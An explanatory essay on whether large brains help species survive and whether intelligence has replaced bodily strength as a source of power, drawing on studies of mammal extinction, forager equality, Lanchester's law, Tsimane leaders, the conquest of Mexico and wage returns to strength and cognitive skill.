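Larger brains may put mammals at greater risk of extinction today. In *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) studied 474 species and scored each one's extinction risk from 0 to 4 using the official list of threatened species. They used path analysis, a statistical method that separates a trait's direct effect from its effects through other traits. Mammals with larger brains for their size had longer pregnancies and weaned their young later, and both traits were associated with a higher risk of extinction.

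On the model's scale of risk, a one-unit rise in the logarithm of pregnancy length added 0.49 (95 per cent interval 0.08 to 1.05), and the same rise in weaning age added 0.51 (0.16 to 0.81). The team found no direct effect of brain size across all the species together. The estimate was 0.41, but its interval, −1.07 to 2.11, is too wide to rule out a real benefit from cleverness or a real cost. Among primates, a larger brain also raised the risk directly.

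Slow breeding matters most when people are killing the animals. It was linked to extinction risk among 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit, but not among 40 species threatened only by habitat loss, though that second group is too small to be conclusive. Larger brains may also reduce the number of offspring. In an experiment cited by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, guppies bred for large brains had 19 per cent fewer young than guppies bred for small ones.

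Large brains do not seem to raise the risk of extinction for birds, possibly because in many species other birds help the mother feed her chicks, so a large brain need not mean fewer young. Human mothers get similar help. Women in foraging societies typically have a child every three or four years, while chimpanzees, with much smaller brains, usually wait five or six. Cooperation may therefore have helped humans avoid much of the slowdown in reproduction that large brains cause in other mammals.

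Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows* reports that the ecologist Eric Abelson found that living mammals with larger brains were more likely to be endangered. But when he studied carnivores from the last 40 million years, he found that larger brains lowered the odds of extinction. According to UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, doubling brain size lowered those odds considerably for most species, but only a little for the largest tenth. Abelson thinks humans have reversed the effect of brain size.

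His explanation fits research on primates. *Slowly but Surely* reports that the young of larger-brained primates survive better, and that larger-brained primates and birds have steadier populations. Steady numbers help a species through ordinary bad years, but a slow breeder still can't replace heavy losses to hunters.

The extinctions that followed the spread of *Homo sapiens* are harder to fit into this account. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammals with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. The living species had brains 83 per cent larger than extinct species of similar size. Much of this gap arises because whole groups with small brains, such as giant ground sloths, disappeared. Correcting for how closely the species were related reduced the gap to 14 per cent. Body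 size alone accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in which species died out, and adding brain size raised this only to 84 per cent.

Large-brained animals may have learned more quickly to avoid hunters with spears, but that ability helps less against guns and bulldozers. The earlier extinctions also removed many large mammals with small brains, so studies of living species can't include them. These results suggest that how much a large brain helps a species depends on what threatens it.

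### The extinction of other hominins

Several other hominins with large brains have died out, including the Neanderthals, who disappeared about 40,000 years ago, and the Denisovans, their relatives in Asia. A skull from Harbin in China, which researchers linked to the Denisovans in 2025, held a brain of about 1,420 cm³, slightly above the modern average. *Homo erectus* had a smaller brain than any of these and survived for well over 1.5 million years, about five times as long as *Homo sapiens* has so far. However, species boundaries in the fossil record are partly a matter of judgement, and some researchers divide *Homo erectus* into several species.

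It is unclear what killed the Neanderthals. They vanished within several thousand years of the main spread of modern humans into Europe, which suggests competition. But they also lived in small, inbred groups. The parents of one woman from the Altai Mountains in Siberia were as closely related as half-siblings. Krist Vaesen and colleagues showed in a 2019 simulation that inbreeding and bad luck could have wiped out such small populations without any competition. The Neanderthals did not disappear completely, since most people outside Africa get 1 to 2 per cent of their DNA from them.

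If modern humans did displace them, a large brain did not protect them from a rival that also had one. That would not mean a large brain was a disadvantage against leopards or cold winters.

### The proposed bottleneck

The ancestors of *Homo sapiens* may have come close to extinction. In 2023 Wangjie Hu and colleagues analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people and estimated that the ancestral population fell by almost 99 per cent about 930,000 years ago, then stayed at about 1,280 breeding individuals for 117,000 years.

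Genomes can preserve evidence of such a bottleneck because people in a small population share ancestors more often. In each generation, the chance that two copies of a gene come from the same parental copy is 1 in 2N, where N is the number of breeding individuals, or 1 in 2,560 when N is 1,280. Over 117,000 years, or about 4,700 generations, roughly 84 per cent of pairs of gene copies would trace back to a shared copy, compared with about 21 per cent in a population with 10,000 breeding individuals. If the bottleneck was real and lasted this long, it should have left a strong mark in everybody's DNA.

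Hu's team found a clear signal of a bottleneck in ten African populations but only a weak one in 40 populations elsewhere. Nick Ashton and Chris Stringer pointed out that archaeological sites show hominins living in several parts of the world during the supposed bottleneck, so it might have affected only one of several populations. Yun Deng and two colleagues later argued that Hu's result was probably a statistical artefact, and Trevor Cousins and Richard Durbin also found the evidence insufficient.

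Earlier genetic work gives only partial support. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* dated a fall in the ancestral population from 100,000 to 10,000 at about 980,000 years ago, but its model assumed a sudden fall and estimated only the date. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* used 14 genomes and found a long population decline between two million and 500,000 years ago, with a recovery by 200,000 years ago. Inferences about very old events are also prone to error. *Dating genomic variants and shared ancestry in population-scale sequencing data* describes another apparent bottleneck, 60,000 to 80,000 generations ago, as a likely artefact even though it appeared in people of every ancestry.

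The severe bottleneck is therefore doubtful. Even if it happened, it would be ambiguous evidence on whether a large brain helps a species last, because it would show that hominins with brains more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's could nearly die out but also recover.

### Klotz's evolutionary argument

Klotz argues that nobody has shown general intelligence to be good for a species over evolutionary time. He judges species mainly by how long they last, because measures such as technology favour humans from the start. Horseshoe crabs, sharks and cyanobacteria (microbes that live by photosynthesis) have nothing like general intelligence. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, sharks for over 400 million years, and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion.

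He also uses mass extinctions as a test. About 76 per cent of species died out after an asteroid struck Earth 66 million years ago. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food and to shelter in burrows or water. Mammals evolved larger brains only afterwards. In the worst mass extinction, 252 million years ago, small and unspecialised animals again did best.

Finally, Klotz describes an "existential risk paradox", in which general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that endangers the species that has it. Humans took about 290,000 years to begin farming and only another 10,000 to build nuclear weapons. Knowledge that helps people cure diseases can also help them make new ones, so he regards the danger as inherent in general intelligence. He concludes that the long-term value of such intelligence is uncertain and may be negative.

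### How well the argument holds up

The comparison with sharks sets a whole group against a single species. There are more than 500 living species of shark, and none of them is 400 million years old. The comparable group for humans is the mammals, which have existed for over 200 million years. A mammal species typically lasts one or two million years, so *Homo sapiens* is still young. Klotz makes the same mistake when he compares the mass of humans with that of all bacteria. He does admit that looking only at surviving lineages is misleading. Trilobites also had no general intelligence, and they died out 252 million years ago.

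Mass extinctions are a poor test because no species with general intelligence was present at any of them. Klotz accepts this but replies that the record still gives no evidence in favour of intelligence, and he finds it telling that palaeontologists don't list it among the traits that helped animals survive. But palaeontologists can't find an effect of brain size unless they measure it, and few fossils preserve enough of the skull. In 2021 Christopher Torres and colleagues described an unusually complete skull of *Ichthyornis*, an extinct seabird. The bird lacked the enlarged forebrain of living birds, and they suggested that an enlarged forebrain had helped the ancestors of living birds to survive the asteroid.

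Intelligence could also give a species the traits that helped others survive mass extinctions. Klotz reports that the most consistent advantage in those extinctions was a wide geographic range. Reasoning and shared knowledge have helped people live on every continent, eat thousands of species and store food underground. But people are still large animals that need a lot of food, and most now depend on a few crops.

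Cyanobacteria fit the existential risk paradox poorly. They released the oxygen that began to build up in the air about 2.4 billion years ago. In 2005 Robert Kopp and colleagues proposed that this oxygen destroyed the methane that had kept the planet warm, and that ice then covered most of the Earth. Geologists still dispute the cause of that ice age. If Kopp's team is right, microbes endangered themselves and much other life without any intelligence. On a smaller scale, people released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in Alaska in 1944. The herd grew to about 6,000, ate most of the lichen it needed in winter, and crashed to 42 by 1966. Humans may be the only species that can see such a danger coming, and that sometimes creates it deliberately.

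The survival of *Homo sapiens* for 300,000 years is only weak evidence about whether intelligence helps a species last. Suppose mammal species last a million years on average, with the same chance of extinction every year. If intelligence doubled that average, a species would have an 86 per cent chance (e^−0.15) of lasting 300,000 years. If intelligence halved it, the chance would still be 55 per cent (e^−0.6). Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should now put the first at only 61 per cent. Even that may be too high, because humans could only consider the question if they had survived.

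The calculation also assumes that the risk has stayed constant, and Klotz's best point is that it has not. For almost all of their history, humans could not have destroyed themselves, so their survival during that time is weak evidence about the danger from nuclear weapons or engineered diseases.

He thinks the strongest objection is that intelligence might also prevent extinction. He replies that no species has yet shown that it can, and that people seem to create extinction risks faster than they learn to control them. People have made some progress on asteroids. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened the time it takes to complete an orbit by about half an hour. Dimorphos is only about 150 metres across, while the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago was probably about 10 kilometres across. But impacts of that size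 are tens of millions of years apart, and people have had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years.

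## Weapons, alliances and the declining weight of bodily strength

The fourth link in the argument is that intelligence also replaced bodily strength as the source of power among people. The two parts of this claim need separate evidence, because strength could have lost importance without intelligence gaining it. It is much easier to show that strength lost importance.

### Hobbes on the weakest and the strongest

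In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes gave the classic reason why a strong man can't rely on his strength. He argued that people are roughly equal because the weakest can kill the strongest, either by "secret machination" or by joining others in the same danger. Even the strongest man is vulnerable while he sleeps. Hobbes thought his readers already accepted this, since they locked their doors at night and their chests against their own servants and children.

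Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mind than in body. He set aside science, which he said few people have, and argued that practical judgement comes from experience, which people gain about equally if they spend the same time on the same things. He also argued that people's contentment with their shares is usually a sign that the shares are equal, and that almost everyone is content with their own share of wisdom. This second argument is weak, because people may overrate themselves.

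Hobbes's argument only partly supports the view that intelligence displaced strength. A weak man can kill a stronger one without being cleverer than him, if he has an opportunity or some friends to help, and a clever victim is almost as vulnerable as a strong one. Hobbes concluded that nobody is secure, "how strong or wise soever he be", until people set up a common power that they all fear.

### Rank among chimpanzees

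Strength matters more among chimpanzees than among humans, but chimpanzees also form alliances. *Zoon politikon* (Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm, 2019) describes two kinds. In one, a male uses supporters to win or keep the top rank, so the top male isn't always the best fighter. In the other, several lower-ranking males combine to stop those above them from taking too much, without changing the order of rank. Wild chimpanzees have also formed large coalitions to drive out or kill a high-ranking male.

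Humans and chimpanzees both form coalitions, so their common ancestor probably did too. But killing is much harder for chimpanzees than for humans. Gintis and colleagues cite cases in which three or four males attacked another for twenty minutes and failed to kill him. A male attacked in his sleep wakes up, fights back and usually comes to little harm. Chimpanzees throw rocks to impress one another but rarely hit anything, and Gintis and colleagues know of no record of any non-human primate using a weapon to injure or kill its own kind. Chimpanzees also cannot tell an absent ally where to meet the next day.

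### Weapons and reversed dominance

A stone or spear lets a weak person do serious damage quickly and from a distance. Neil Roach and colleagues argued in 2013 that *Homo erectus* already had a shoulder suited to fast, accurate throwing. The oldest well-preserved throwing weapons are the wooden spears from Schöningen in Germany, which are between 200,000 and 300,000 years old. The archaeologist Barbara Isaac collected accounts of early meetings between Europeans and foragers in which volleys of stones caused serious injuries faster than muskets did.

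The anthropologist James Woodburn thought that hunting weapons explained why many foragers are so equal. Any man who can kill game can also ambush a person, even if he is weak or unskilled, and nobody can guard against ambush all the time, so holding wealth or power over others is dangerous. A would-be tyrant gains less from a spear than the others do, because he could already hurt them without one, while they could barely hurt him. Once everyone is armed, each side can kill the other, and whoever plans an ambush chooses the moment.

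Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, argued that foragers create this equality deliberately. In his view, people still want to dominate, but the followers act together to dominate anyone who tries to become their master. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy. If ridicule and exclusion fail to stop a violent man, the group may kill him, often by having a close relative do it, which makes revenge by his family less likely. Boehm also thought that language helped such groups define what they forbade and keep track of who had done it.

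Richard Lee recorded the killing of /Twi, a !Kung man who had killed three people. Members of his community ambushed and wounded him in daylight. The men shot him with poisoned arrows as he lay dying, and after his death men and women stabbed the body with spears, so that they all shared responsibility.

For a later survey, Boehm found 339 detailed studies of foragers and judged that 150 described societies simple enough to compare with those of the last ice age. He coded 65 of these and found the same pattern of control from below in widely different environments.

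Researchers disagree about how far back the pattern goes. *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) criticises those who assumed that equality must have been innate in early hominins because it is common among modern foragers. Gintis and colleagues trace the role of weapons back about two million years. Wrangham (2021), in *The Execution Hypothesis for the Evolution of a Morality of Fairness*, dates reversed dominance to about 300,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* appeared. Such a large gap is not surprising, since behaviour leaves few fossils. Wrangham also puts an alliance of adult men at the head of the new hierarchy. Such an alliance could restrain a bully while still controlling women and younger men, so "equality" may describe relations among the allied men better than the whole society.

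Gintis and colleagues say that their account would be in doubt if another primate in large mixed groups controlled its dominant members in this way without lethal weapons, but they know of none. Muriquis, which are Brazilian monkeys, are fairly equal, but the males have little reason to fight because no male can easily monopolise the females. The test is still weak because humans, the only species with both weapons and reversed dominance, also differ from other primates in language, food sharing and shared care of children.

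### Lanchester's square law

Weapons that work at a distance also make numbers matter more. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester explained why in 1914, when he was writing about aircraft in war. Suppose that A fighters of quality a face B fighters of quality b, where quality is the rate at which one fighter puts opponents out of action. If everyone can attack at once, each side shrinks at a rate that depends on the size and quality of the other:

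dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Multiplying the first equation by aA and the second by bB gives −abAB in both cases. This means that aA² and bB² fall by equal amounts throughout the fight, and the side that starts with the smaller total reaches zero first. Therefore

fighting strength = quality × number²

The number of fighters is squared because an extra fighter adds another attack and also gives the enemy another target. Three people of quality 1 have a strength of 1 × 3² = 9, and one person of quality 4 has a strength of 4 × 1² = 4. The lone fighter would need a quality above 9 to win.

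The stronger man does better if his three opponents can't all reach him at once. In a narrow passage where they must fight him one at a time, a side's strength is quality × number. His quality is 4 and each of theirs is 1, so he wins by 4 to 3. He also wins in the open if he catches them separately, because each has a strength of 1, and 4 − 1 − 1 − 1 leaves him with 1. The three can more easily attack him at once if they have spears and arrows, and if they can use speech to arrange to arrive together.

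The law simplifies by assuming that each fighter attacks at a constant rate, can reach any enemy, and never hides, tires or runs away. It also treats losses as continuous, so three fighters can become 2.2, which makes little sense in such a small fight. If hits instead come at random at the same average rates, the lone fighter has a 4/7 chance of killing one opponent before they kill him, then a 4/6 chance against the remaining two and a 4/5 chance against the last, so he wins about 30 per cent of the time.

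Each of the three has about a 42 per cent chance of dying. Few people would accept that risk if they could leave the job to somebody else, so greater numbers are little use unless people can trust one another to turn up. An ambush removes much of the danger because the victim may never be able to strike back.

Real battles fit the law only loosely. In 1954 J. H. Engel showed that it described American losses on Iwo Jima well, but later studies of the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes found that neither of Lanchester's simple formulas fitted. But in 2002 Michael Wilson and two colleagues reported that a model based on the law predicted when wild chimpanzees would approach the recorded call of a strange male. Numbers were therefore probably important in fights long before anyone could make spears or speak.

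### Who leads in small societies

Strength still has some influence on who leads. Research among the Tsimane, who live by farming, fishing and hunting in lowland Bolivia, shows that their leaders tend to be stronger than other people.

Von Rueden, Gurven and Kaplan (2008), in *The multiple dimensions of male social status in an Amazonian society*, studied all 57 men in one village. They measured the men's bodies and asked 29 of them to judge photographs of the others for traits such as fighting ability, influence and number of allies. The table shows how strongly each trait predicted four kinds of status. A value of 0.5 means that a man one standard deviation above average on the trait ranked half a standard deviation higher in status than a man who was average on that trait and the same on the others.

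| Kind of status | Body size | Social support | Other clear predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning a fight between two men | 0.54 | 0.27 | None |
| Getting his way in a group | 0.29 | 0.47 | None |
| Influence in the whole community | 0.09 (unclear) | 0.63 | Schooling, Spanish and wage work, 0.30 |
| Respect | 0.03 (unclear) | 0.40 | Hunting and food production, 0.36 |

Size mattered most in a fight between two men and seemed to have almost no separate effect on influence in the whole community. This fits Hobbes's reasoning, since a man with many allies doesn't have to win his own fights. But larger men also had more support, and the unadjusted correlation between size and community influence was 0.54. Size may therefore increase a man's influence indirectly, by attracting allies.

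The study's measures of support and influence may partly reflect the same impression. The same men judged both who had allies and who had influence, and the number of allies alone accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in influence. The study also included no test of mental ability, so its closest evidence about cognition is schooling and knowledge of Spanish, which show what a man had learned.

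*Leadership in an Egalitarian Society* (von Rueden, Gurven and colleagues, 2014) examines the elected heads of 34 Tsimane villages, who represent the village to outsiders and settle disputes but can't force anyone to obey. Even so, they were 2.8 kilograms heavier than other men of their age and village, and scored 7.1 kilograms higher on a combined measure of muscle strength. They were also richer and had about one more adult relative in the village. The team found no clear difference in schooling or fluency in Spanish.

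Ten groups of seven men also tried two puzzles, one of which was to pass everyone through a web of ropes without touching it. Each group elected a leader for one of the puzzles. In one village, the men chosen tended to be good fighters, but they also ranked high for trustworthiness and good advice. In the other village, no trait stood out, though only four groups took part there. Across all ten groups, those with physically stronger leaders finished faster. Having an elected leader made no clear difference to the time taken, which averaged 21.8 minutes with a leader and 22.8 without.

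Von Rueden and colleagues suggest that people who dislike bossy leaders still choose strong ones because a strong man can hold a group's attention and restrain troublemakers with less fear of retaliation. On this view, followers give him authority because his strength is useful to them, and they can withdraw it. *The dynamics of men's cooperation and social status in a small-scale society*, which followed Tsimane men over time, found that strength and size were also associated with later gains in status.

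The Tsimane have no recorded history of war between villages, and strength may matter more where groups do fight. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* argues that groups facing a rival tolerate, and sometimes support, domineering leaders. Intimidation also works without anyone's approval. *Dominance in Humans*, by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, reviews growing evidence that people still gain rank through threats, and that this differs from prestige, which people earn by being skilled or useful.

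Garfield, Syme and Hagen (2020), in *Universal and variable leadership dimensions across human societies*, coded 1,212 passages about leadership from ethnographies of 59 mostly non-industrial populations. They looked for 109 features, including leaders' qualities and what leaders and followers gained. Ethnographers widely described leaders as intelligent and knowledgeable, and as people who settled conflicts. Leaders with the authority to coerce others were uncommon among hunter-gatherers.

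This is the best evidence that intelligence matters for leadership in small societies, but it comes from descriptions, and people may call a man wise because he leads. It is also hard to separate intelligence from other qualities. Garfield and Hagen's *Investigating evolutionary models of leadership among recently settled Ethiopian hunter-gatherers* found strong positive correlations among most of the traits that theories attribute to leaders in a study of the Chabu of Ethiopia. People who considered a man clever often considered him strong and productive too.

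### How rulers came back

Reversed dominance works as long as the person who wants to rule has only himself and perhaps a few relatives on his side. Gintis and colleagues argue that storable wealth changed this. A man with full granaries can feed guards to protect him from the people who would otherwise kill him. They add that wealth made such rule possible but not inevitable, since farming led to great political inequality in only a few societies, and states emerged only after a millennium of settled agriculture.

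A ruler with guards needs very little strength of his own. Louis XIV became king of France in 1643, when he was four. He knew nothing about government either, and others governed for him, but the throne was his because most French people accepted the rules of succession. Guards are also a danger to the person they protect. Officers of the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's bodyguard, helped to kill Caligula in AD 41. The philosopher David Hume argued in the 1740s that the governed always have more force than their rulers, so every government depends on opinion, including each soldier's opinion that the others will obey.

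### From the longbow to the bomb

Soldiers still needed bodily strength long after kings could rule without it. The longbows found on the *Mary Rose*, an English warship that sank in 1545, needed a pull of roughly 45 to 80 kilograms, and archers trained for years to draw them. A recruit could learn to fire a musket in a few weeks, and his strength did not affect how much harm the bullet did.

Guns didn't make people equal in the way that poisoned arrows had, because not everyone could afford the same guns. Gintis and colleagues quote Aristotle, who thought that cavalry favoured rule by the few, since only rich men could keep horses, and that light infantry and navies favoured democracy. They apply his reasoning to gunpowder. Cannon helped fifteenth-century kings strengthen their states, while accurate rifles later made foot soldiers indispensable. In their view, this dependence on foot soldiers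 gave twentieth-century Europe's democracy movements much of their strength, because conscripts would not fight hard for a state that excluded them from government.

That last step is doubtful. Soviet conscripts had no real say in their government, yet they did most of the fighting against the German army between 1941 and 1945. Aristotle's more modest point, that rulers have to bargain with whoever supplies their force, is easier to defend. For this reason, Gintis and colleagues worry about robots that could replace soldiers in war and crowd control. A ruler with such robots would no longer need soldiers' consent, although the power would still belong to the person giving the orders.

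The power of nuclear weapons comes from science rather than bodily strength. The Manhattan Project, which built the first ones, employed about 130,000 people at its peak. But the scientists who understood the bomb best did not control it. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first publishing surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. The petition did not reach him before the bombing.

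Nuclear weapons restored something like Hobbes's equality between states. North Korea would lose a conventional war with the United States, whose economy is roughly a thousand times larger, but it may be able to destroy American cities. Lanchester's law does not apply here, because a state that can already destroy its enemy gains little from doubling its arsenal.

### The conquest of Mexico

People often attribute the Spanish conquest of Mexico to superior knowledge. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and by August 1521 he held the ruins of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital and one of the largest cities in the world. His men had steel swords, horses, crossbows and a few cannon, while their opponents mostly fought with weapons of wood and stone.

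Those advantages were not enough in June 1520, when the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the city and killed hundreds of them. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state that had been at war with the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans could have killed them, and some of their leaders wanted to, but they chose to renew the alliance.

When Cortés returned to besiege the city in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, by some estimates well over 100,000. If the 900 Spaniards had faced 50,000 warriors alone and in the open, Lanchester's formula implies that each Spaniard would have needed more than 3,000 times the quality of an Aztec fighter. Steel and horses gave the Spaniards a large advantage, but one far smaller than that.

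Smallpox from Europe also helped the Spaniards. It reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. Most of the Spaniards were immune because they had survived it earlier in life. Nobody planned the epidemic or understood how it worked, and it also killed many of Cortés's allies.

Technique still made a difference. Cortés had thirteen small warships built to control the lake around the city, and Tlaxcalan porters carried the parts over the mountains. He also depended on Malintzin, an Indigenous woman who spoke Nahuatl and Maya, to negotiate. It took skill to hold such an alliance together. But the Tlaxcalan leaders had their own plans, and even before the Spanish arrived they had good reasons to want the Aztecs defeated, so the outcome is poor evidence that one side reasoned better than the other.

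### Whether intelligence replaced force

The futurist Alvin Toffler gave the best-known modern version of the opposite view in *Powershift* (1990), which ranks three sources of power by quality. Violence ranks lowest because it can only punish. Wealth ranks higher because it can also reward. Knowledge ranks highest because it can persuade people to want what you want, makes force and wealth more effective, and is not used up. He thought power was shifting towards knowledge, partly because modern economies depend on it so heavily.

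Toffler ranks the sources of power by their flexibility, not by which would win in a conflict. Knowledge can be used in more ways than force, but someone who has it can still be robbed by force. Toffler recognised that the threat of force backs the law, including the laws that protect patents and bank accounts.

Force never went away, as a common objection to the fourth link points out. /Twi's neighbours used arrows, kings used guards, and nuclear states keep missiles ready. The objection adds that intelligence only came to decide who could organise force. But any one person's muscles came to matter less, and using the word "strength" for both armies and muscles hides that difference.

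The claim that power has shifted to intelligence is too strong. Knowledge of metals, explosives or shipbuilding makes organised force more effective, and planning an alliance takes thought. But even a very clever strategist can't command soldiers unless they have some reason to obey him, and people also gain command through birth, money, election, reputation or kin, as the four-year-old Louis and the Tsimane village heads did. If Hobbes was even roughly right that practical judgement is fairly equal, differences in individual intelligence are often too small to outweigh these advantages.

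## From muscle to cognitive skill in work, wealth and office

Muscles have lost value in work as well as in fighting, mainly because engines supply physical effort far more cheaply than people can. Visualizing Energy's *How the power of machines transformed the world* puts the sustained output of a draught animal at about 600 watts, six to eight times that of a person, so a labourer sustains about 75 to 100 watts. A small car's engine can produce about 75 kilowatts, as much as 1,000 labourers at the lower figure.

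### What fuel did to the value of muscle

A labourer who sustains 75 watts for eight hours does 0.6 kilowatt-hours of work. A litre of petrol contains about 9.5 kilowatt-hours. An engine that turns a quarter of that into motion does about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of work, as much as the labourer does in four days. In rich countries the petrol costs much less than an hour's wages.

The human capacity for heavy work changed little between antiquity and industrialisation. Animals were the first substitute for human muscle. A strong man needs about 400 hours to till a hectare by hand and about 65 hours with a pair of oxen. But working animals need feed, and in 1910 growing it took up about a fifth of American farmland. Better equipment also got more work out of each animal. According to *Energy and Civilization* (Smil, 2017), a heavy nineteenth-century horse with iron shoes, a collar harness and a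 good road could pull 20 times the load of its lighter, unshod ancestor on a muddy road.

In a column quoted by the blog himaginary (2011), the historian Tony Wrigley estimated that people and draught animals supplied roughly half of England's energy in Tudor times. By the mid-nineteenth century, coal supplied well over 90 per cent. *Annual Energy Consumption in England and Wales, 1560s to 1850s*, which The Geography of Transport Systems adapted from Wrigley's data, shows that people, draught animals and firewood were the main sources until the mid-seventeenth century.

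These are shares of all energy, including heat, so they make engines seem to have replaced muscles earlier than they did. Soft Machines' *England’s early energy transition to fossil fuels* argues that England turned to coal mainly for heat, not for steam engines. Wrigley also counted the food and fodder that people and animals ate, most of which only keeps a body alive. By his figures, they ate more than three times as much in the 1850s as in the 1560s, because there were many more people. Muscle's share fell because coal use grew much faster.

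Smil (2004) pointed out that industrial countries finished replacing muscles with engines only in the twentieth century, and that many low-income economies still haven't. In 1950, people and animals still did about 80 per cent of the physical work on the world's farms.

As engines replaced draft animals, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Human employment grew over the same period because a worker can steer a tractor, repair it or keep its accounts.

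### Brain and brawn as two inputs

Economists describe this difference by treating strength and thinking as separate inputs to production. In the model of Galor and Weil (1996), in *The Gender Gap, Fertility, and Growth*, men and women supply equal amounts of mental labour, but men supply more strength. To keep the mathematics simple, women in the model supply no strength at all. Output is

Y = a[αK^ρ + (1 − α)M^ρ]^(1/ρ) + bP

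Here K is capital, such as machines, M is mental labour and P is physical labour. The numbers a, b and α are constants, and ρ sets how easily capital can replace mental labour. Physical labour is outside the brackets, so an extra unit of it always adds b, however many machines there are. Mental labour is inside the brackets with capital, and each unit of it adds more when there are more machines.

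The table uses the simplest case, with ρ close to 0, a = 2, α = ½, b = 1 and one unit of mental labour per couple. Mental labour then earns √K, where K is the capital per couple.

| Capital per couple | Pay for strength | Pay for thinking | Woman's pay as a share of man's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 16 | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 91% |

Strength adds as much to a man's pay in the last row as in the first, but its share of that pay falls from half to an eleventh. In a 1993 draft, Galor and Weil gave the example of digging ditches: men are far more productive than women when everyone has a shovel, but their advantage is much smaller when everyone has a mechanical digger. They added that machines replace strength better than they replace thinking, "at least so far". That qualification matters more now that AI does some kinds of mental work.

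The model also has a feedback loop. As women's pay rises, couples lose more income when they spend time raising children, so they have fewer children. Smaller families leave more capital for each worker in the next generation, which raises women's pay again.

In the United States, the earnings of women in full-time work rose from 46 per cent of men's in 1890 to 67 per cent in 1988. This fits the model, but women's schooling, contraception, the law and employers' prejudices also changed over that period. Everyone in the model has the same mental ability, so it can explain why mental work came to pay better than physical work, but it can't show whether more intelligent people earn more.

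### Strength and schooling in rural Bangladesh

Where most work is still physical, strength can affect how long a child stays at school. Pitt, Rosenzweig and Hassan (2012), in *Human Capital Investment and the Gender Division of Labor in a Brawn-Based Economy*, studied this in rural Bangladesh. They assumed that every worker has some skill and some strength, that occupations reward the two differently, and that people choose the work in which their own mixture pays best. In their model, pay in an occupation is proportional to

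skill^α × strength^(1 − α)

where α is higher in occupations that depend more on skill. Doubling a worker's strength raises pay by 74 per cent if α is 0.2, as it might be for pulling a rickshaw, but by only 15 per cent if α is 0.8, as it might be for office work.

The data came from surveys in 1981–2, 2001–2 and 2007–8, which followed people from the original villages even if they had moved. Fieldworkers weighed and measured everyone, and recorded everything most of them ate and did over 24 hours. The researchers used these data to estimate each person's natural body mass, meaning the part that diet, activity, age and similar factors did not explain. They visited some households several times to measure the error in these estimates.

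In the 2007–8 survey, men's grip strength averaged 37.3 kilograms and women's 24.3. The table gives estimates from a 2010 draft by Pitt and colleagues for people whose natural body mass was one standard deviation above average.

| Outcome | Men and boys | Women and girls |
|---|---|---|
| Grip strength | 5.9% higher | Less than a quarter of the men's effect (unclear) |
| Being in school at ages 10 to 15 | 6.6% less likely | 1.5% more likely (unclear) |
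| Years of schooling completed | 0.48 fewer | 0.2 more (unclear) |
| Type of work as an adult | More physical | Less physical |

If the model is right, larger boys left school earlier because their work was worth more. Men earned 7.1 per cent more a day for each additional standard deviation of body mass, even though larger men had less schooling. To check whether larger boys left because they were less able, the team gave adults a short puzzle test that requires no reading. Larger men scored almost 3 per cent lower, but the difference disappeared among men with the same schooling. Body mass may also raise pay through better general health, so strength may not account for all of the 7.1 per cent.

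Over the two decades from 1981–2, schooling spread in these villages, but strength did not lose its value to men. People became taller and heavier, probably because they were ill less often. Girls overtook boys in school attendance. The share of men aged 20 to 49 in physically active occupations rose from 67 to 72 per cent, while the share of women fell from 9 to 3 per cent. New technology is unlikely to have caused these changes, because farm wages hardly grew.

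### What employers pay for cognitive skill

In richer economies, cognitive skill pays well almost everywhere, but how well depends on the country's economy. In 2015 Eric Hanushek and colleagues compared workers in 23 countries who had taken the same numeracy test. Among full-time workers aged 35 to 54, those who scored one standard deviation higher earned about 18 per cent more an hour on average. The difference was about 12 per cent in Sweden and 28 per cent in the United States, and it was smaller in countries with strong unions, strict limits on dismissal and large public sectors.

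Among people with the same number of years of schooling, the average return fell to about 10 per cent. It's hard to say which figure better measures the value of intelligence. Schools teach numeracy, which is a reason to use the lower figure, but people who are good with numbers also stay at school longer, which is a reason to use the higher one. Some jobs also give people practice with numbers, so part of the effect may come from work raising test scores.

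The return to cognitive ability can also fall over time. In a 2014 study, Gonzalo Castex and Evgenia Dechter compared two groups of young Americans and found that cognitive test scores had a 30 to 50 per cent larger effect on wages in the 1980s than in the 2000s. The return to schooling rose over the same period. They attributed the lower return to ability to slower technical change, since ability helps most when people have to learn new methods. A 2017 comparison of 32 countries by Hanushek and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, because skills paid more in economies that had recently grown faster.

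David Deming found in 2017 that social skill had a much larger effect on Americans' wages in the 2000s than in the 1980s and 1990s. Between 1980 and 2012, jobs that required a lot of social interaction grew by almost 12 percentage points as a share of American employment, while jobs that required a lot of mathematics but little interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Deming's explanation is that team members gain by trading tasks so that each does what they do best, and that socially skilled people can arrange these trades more easily.

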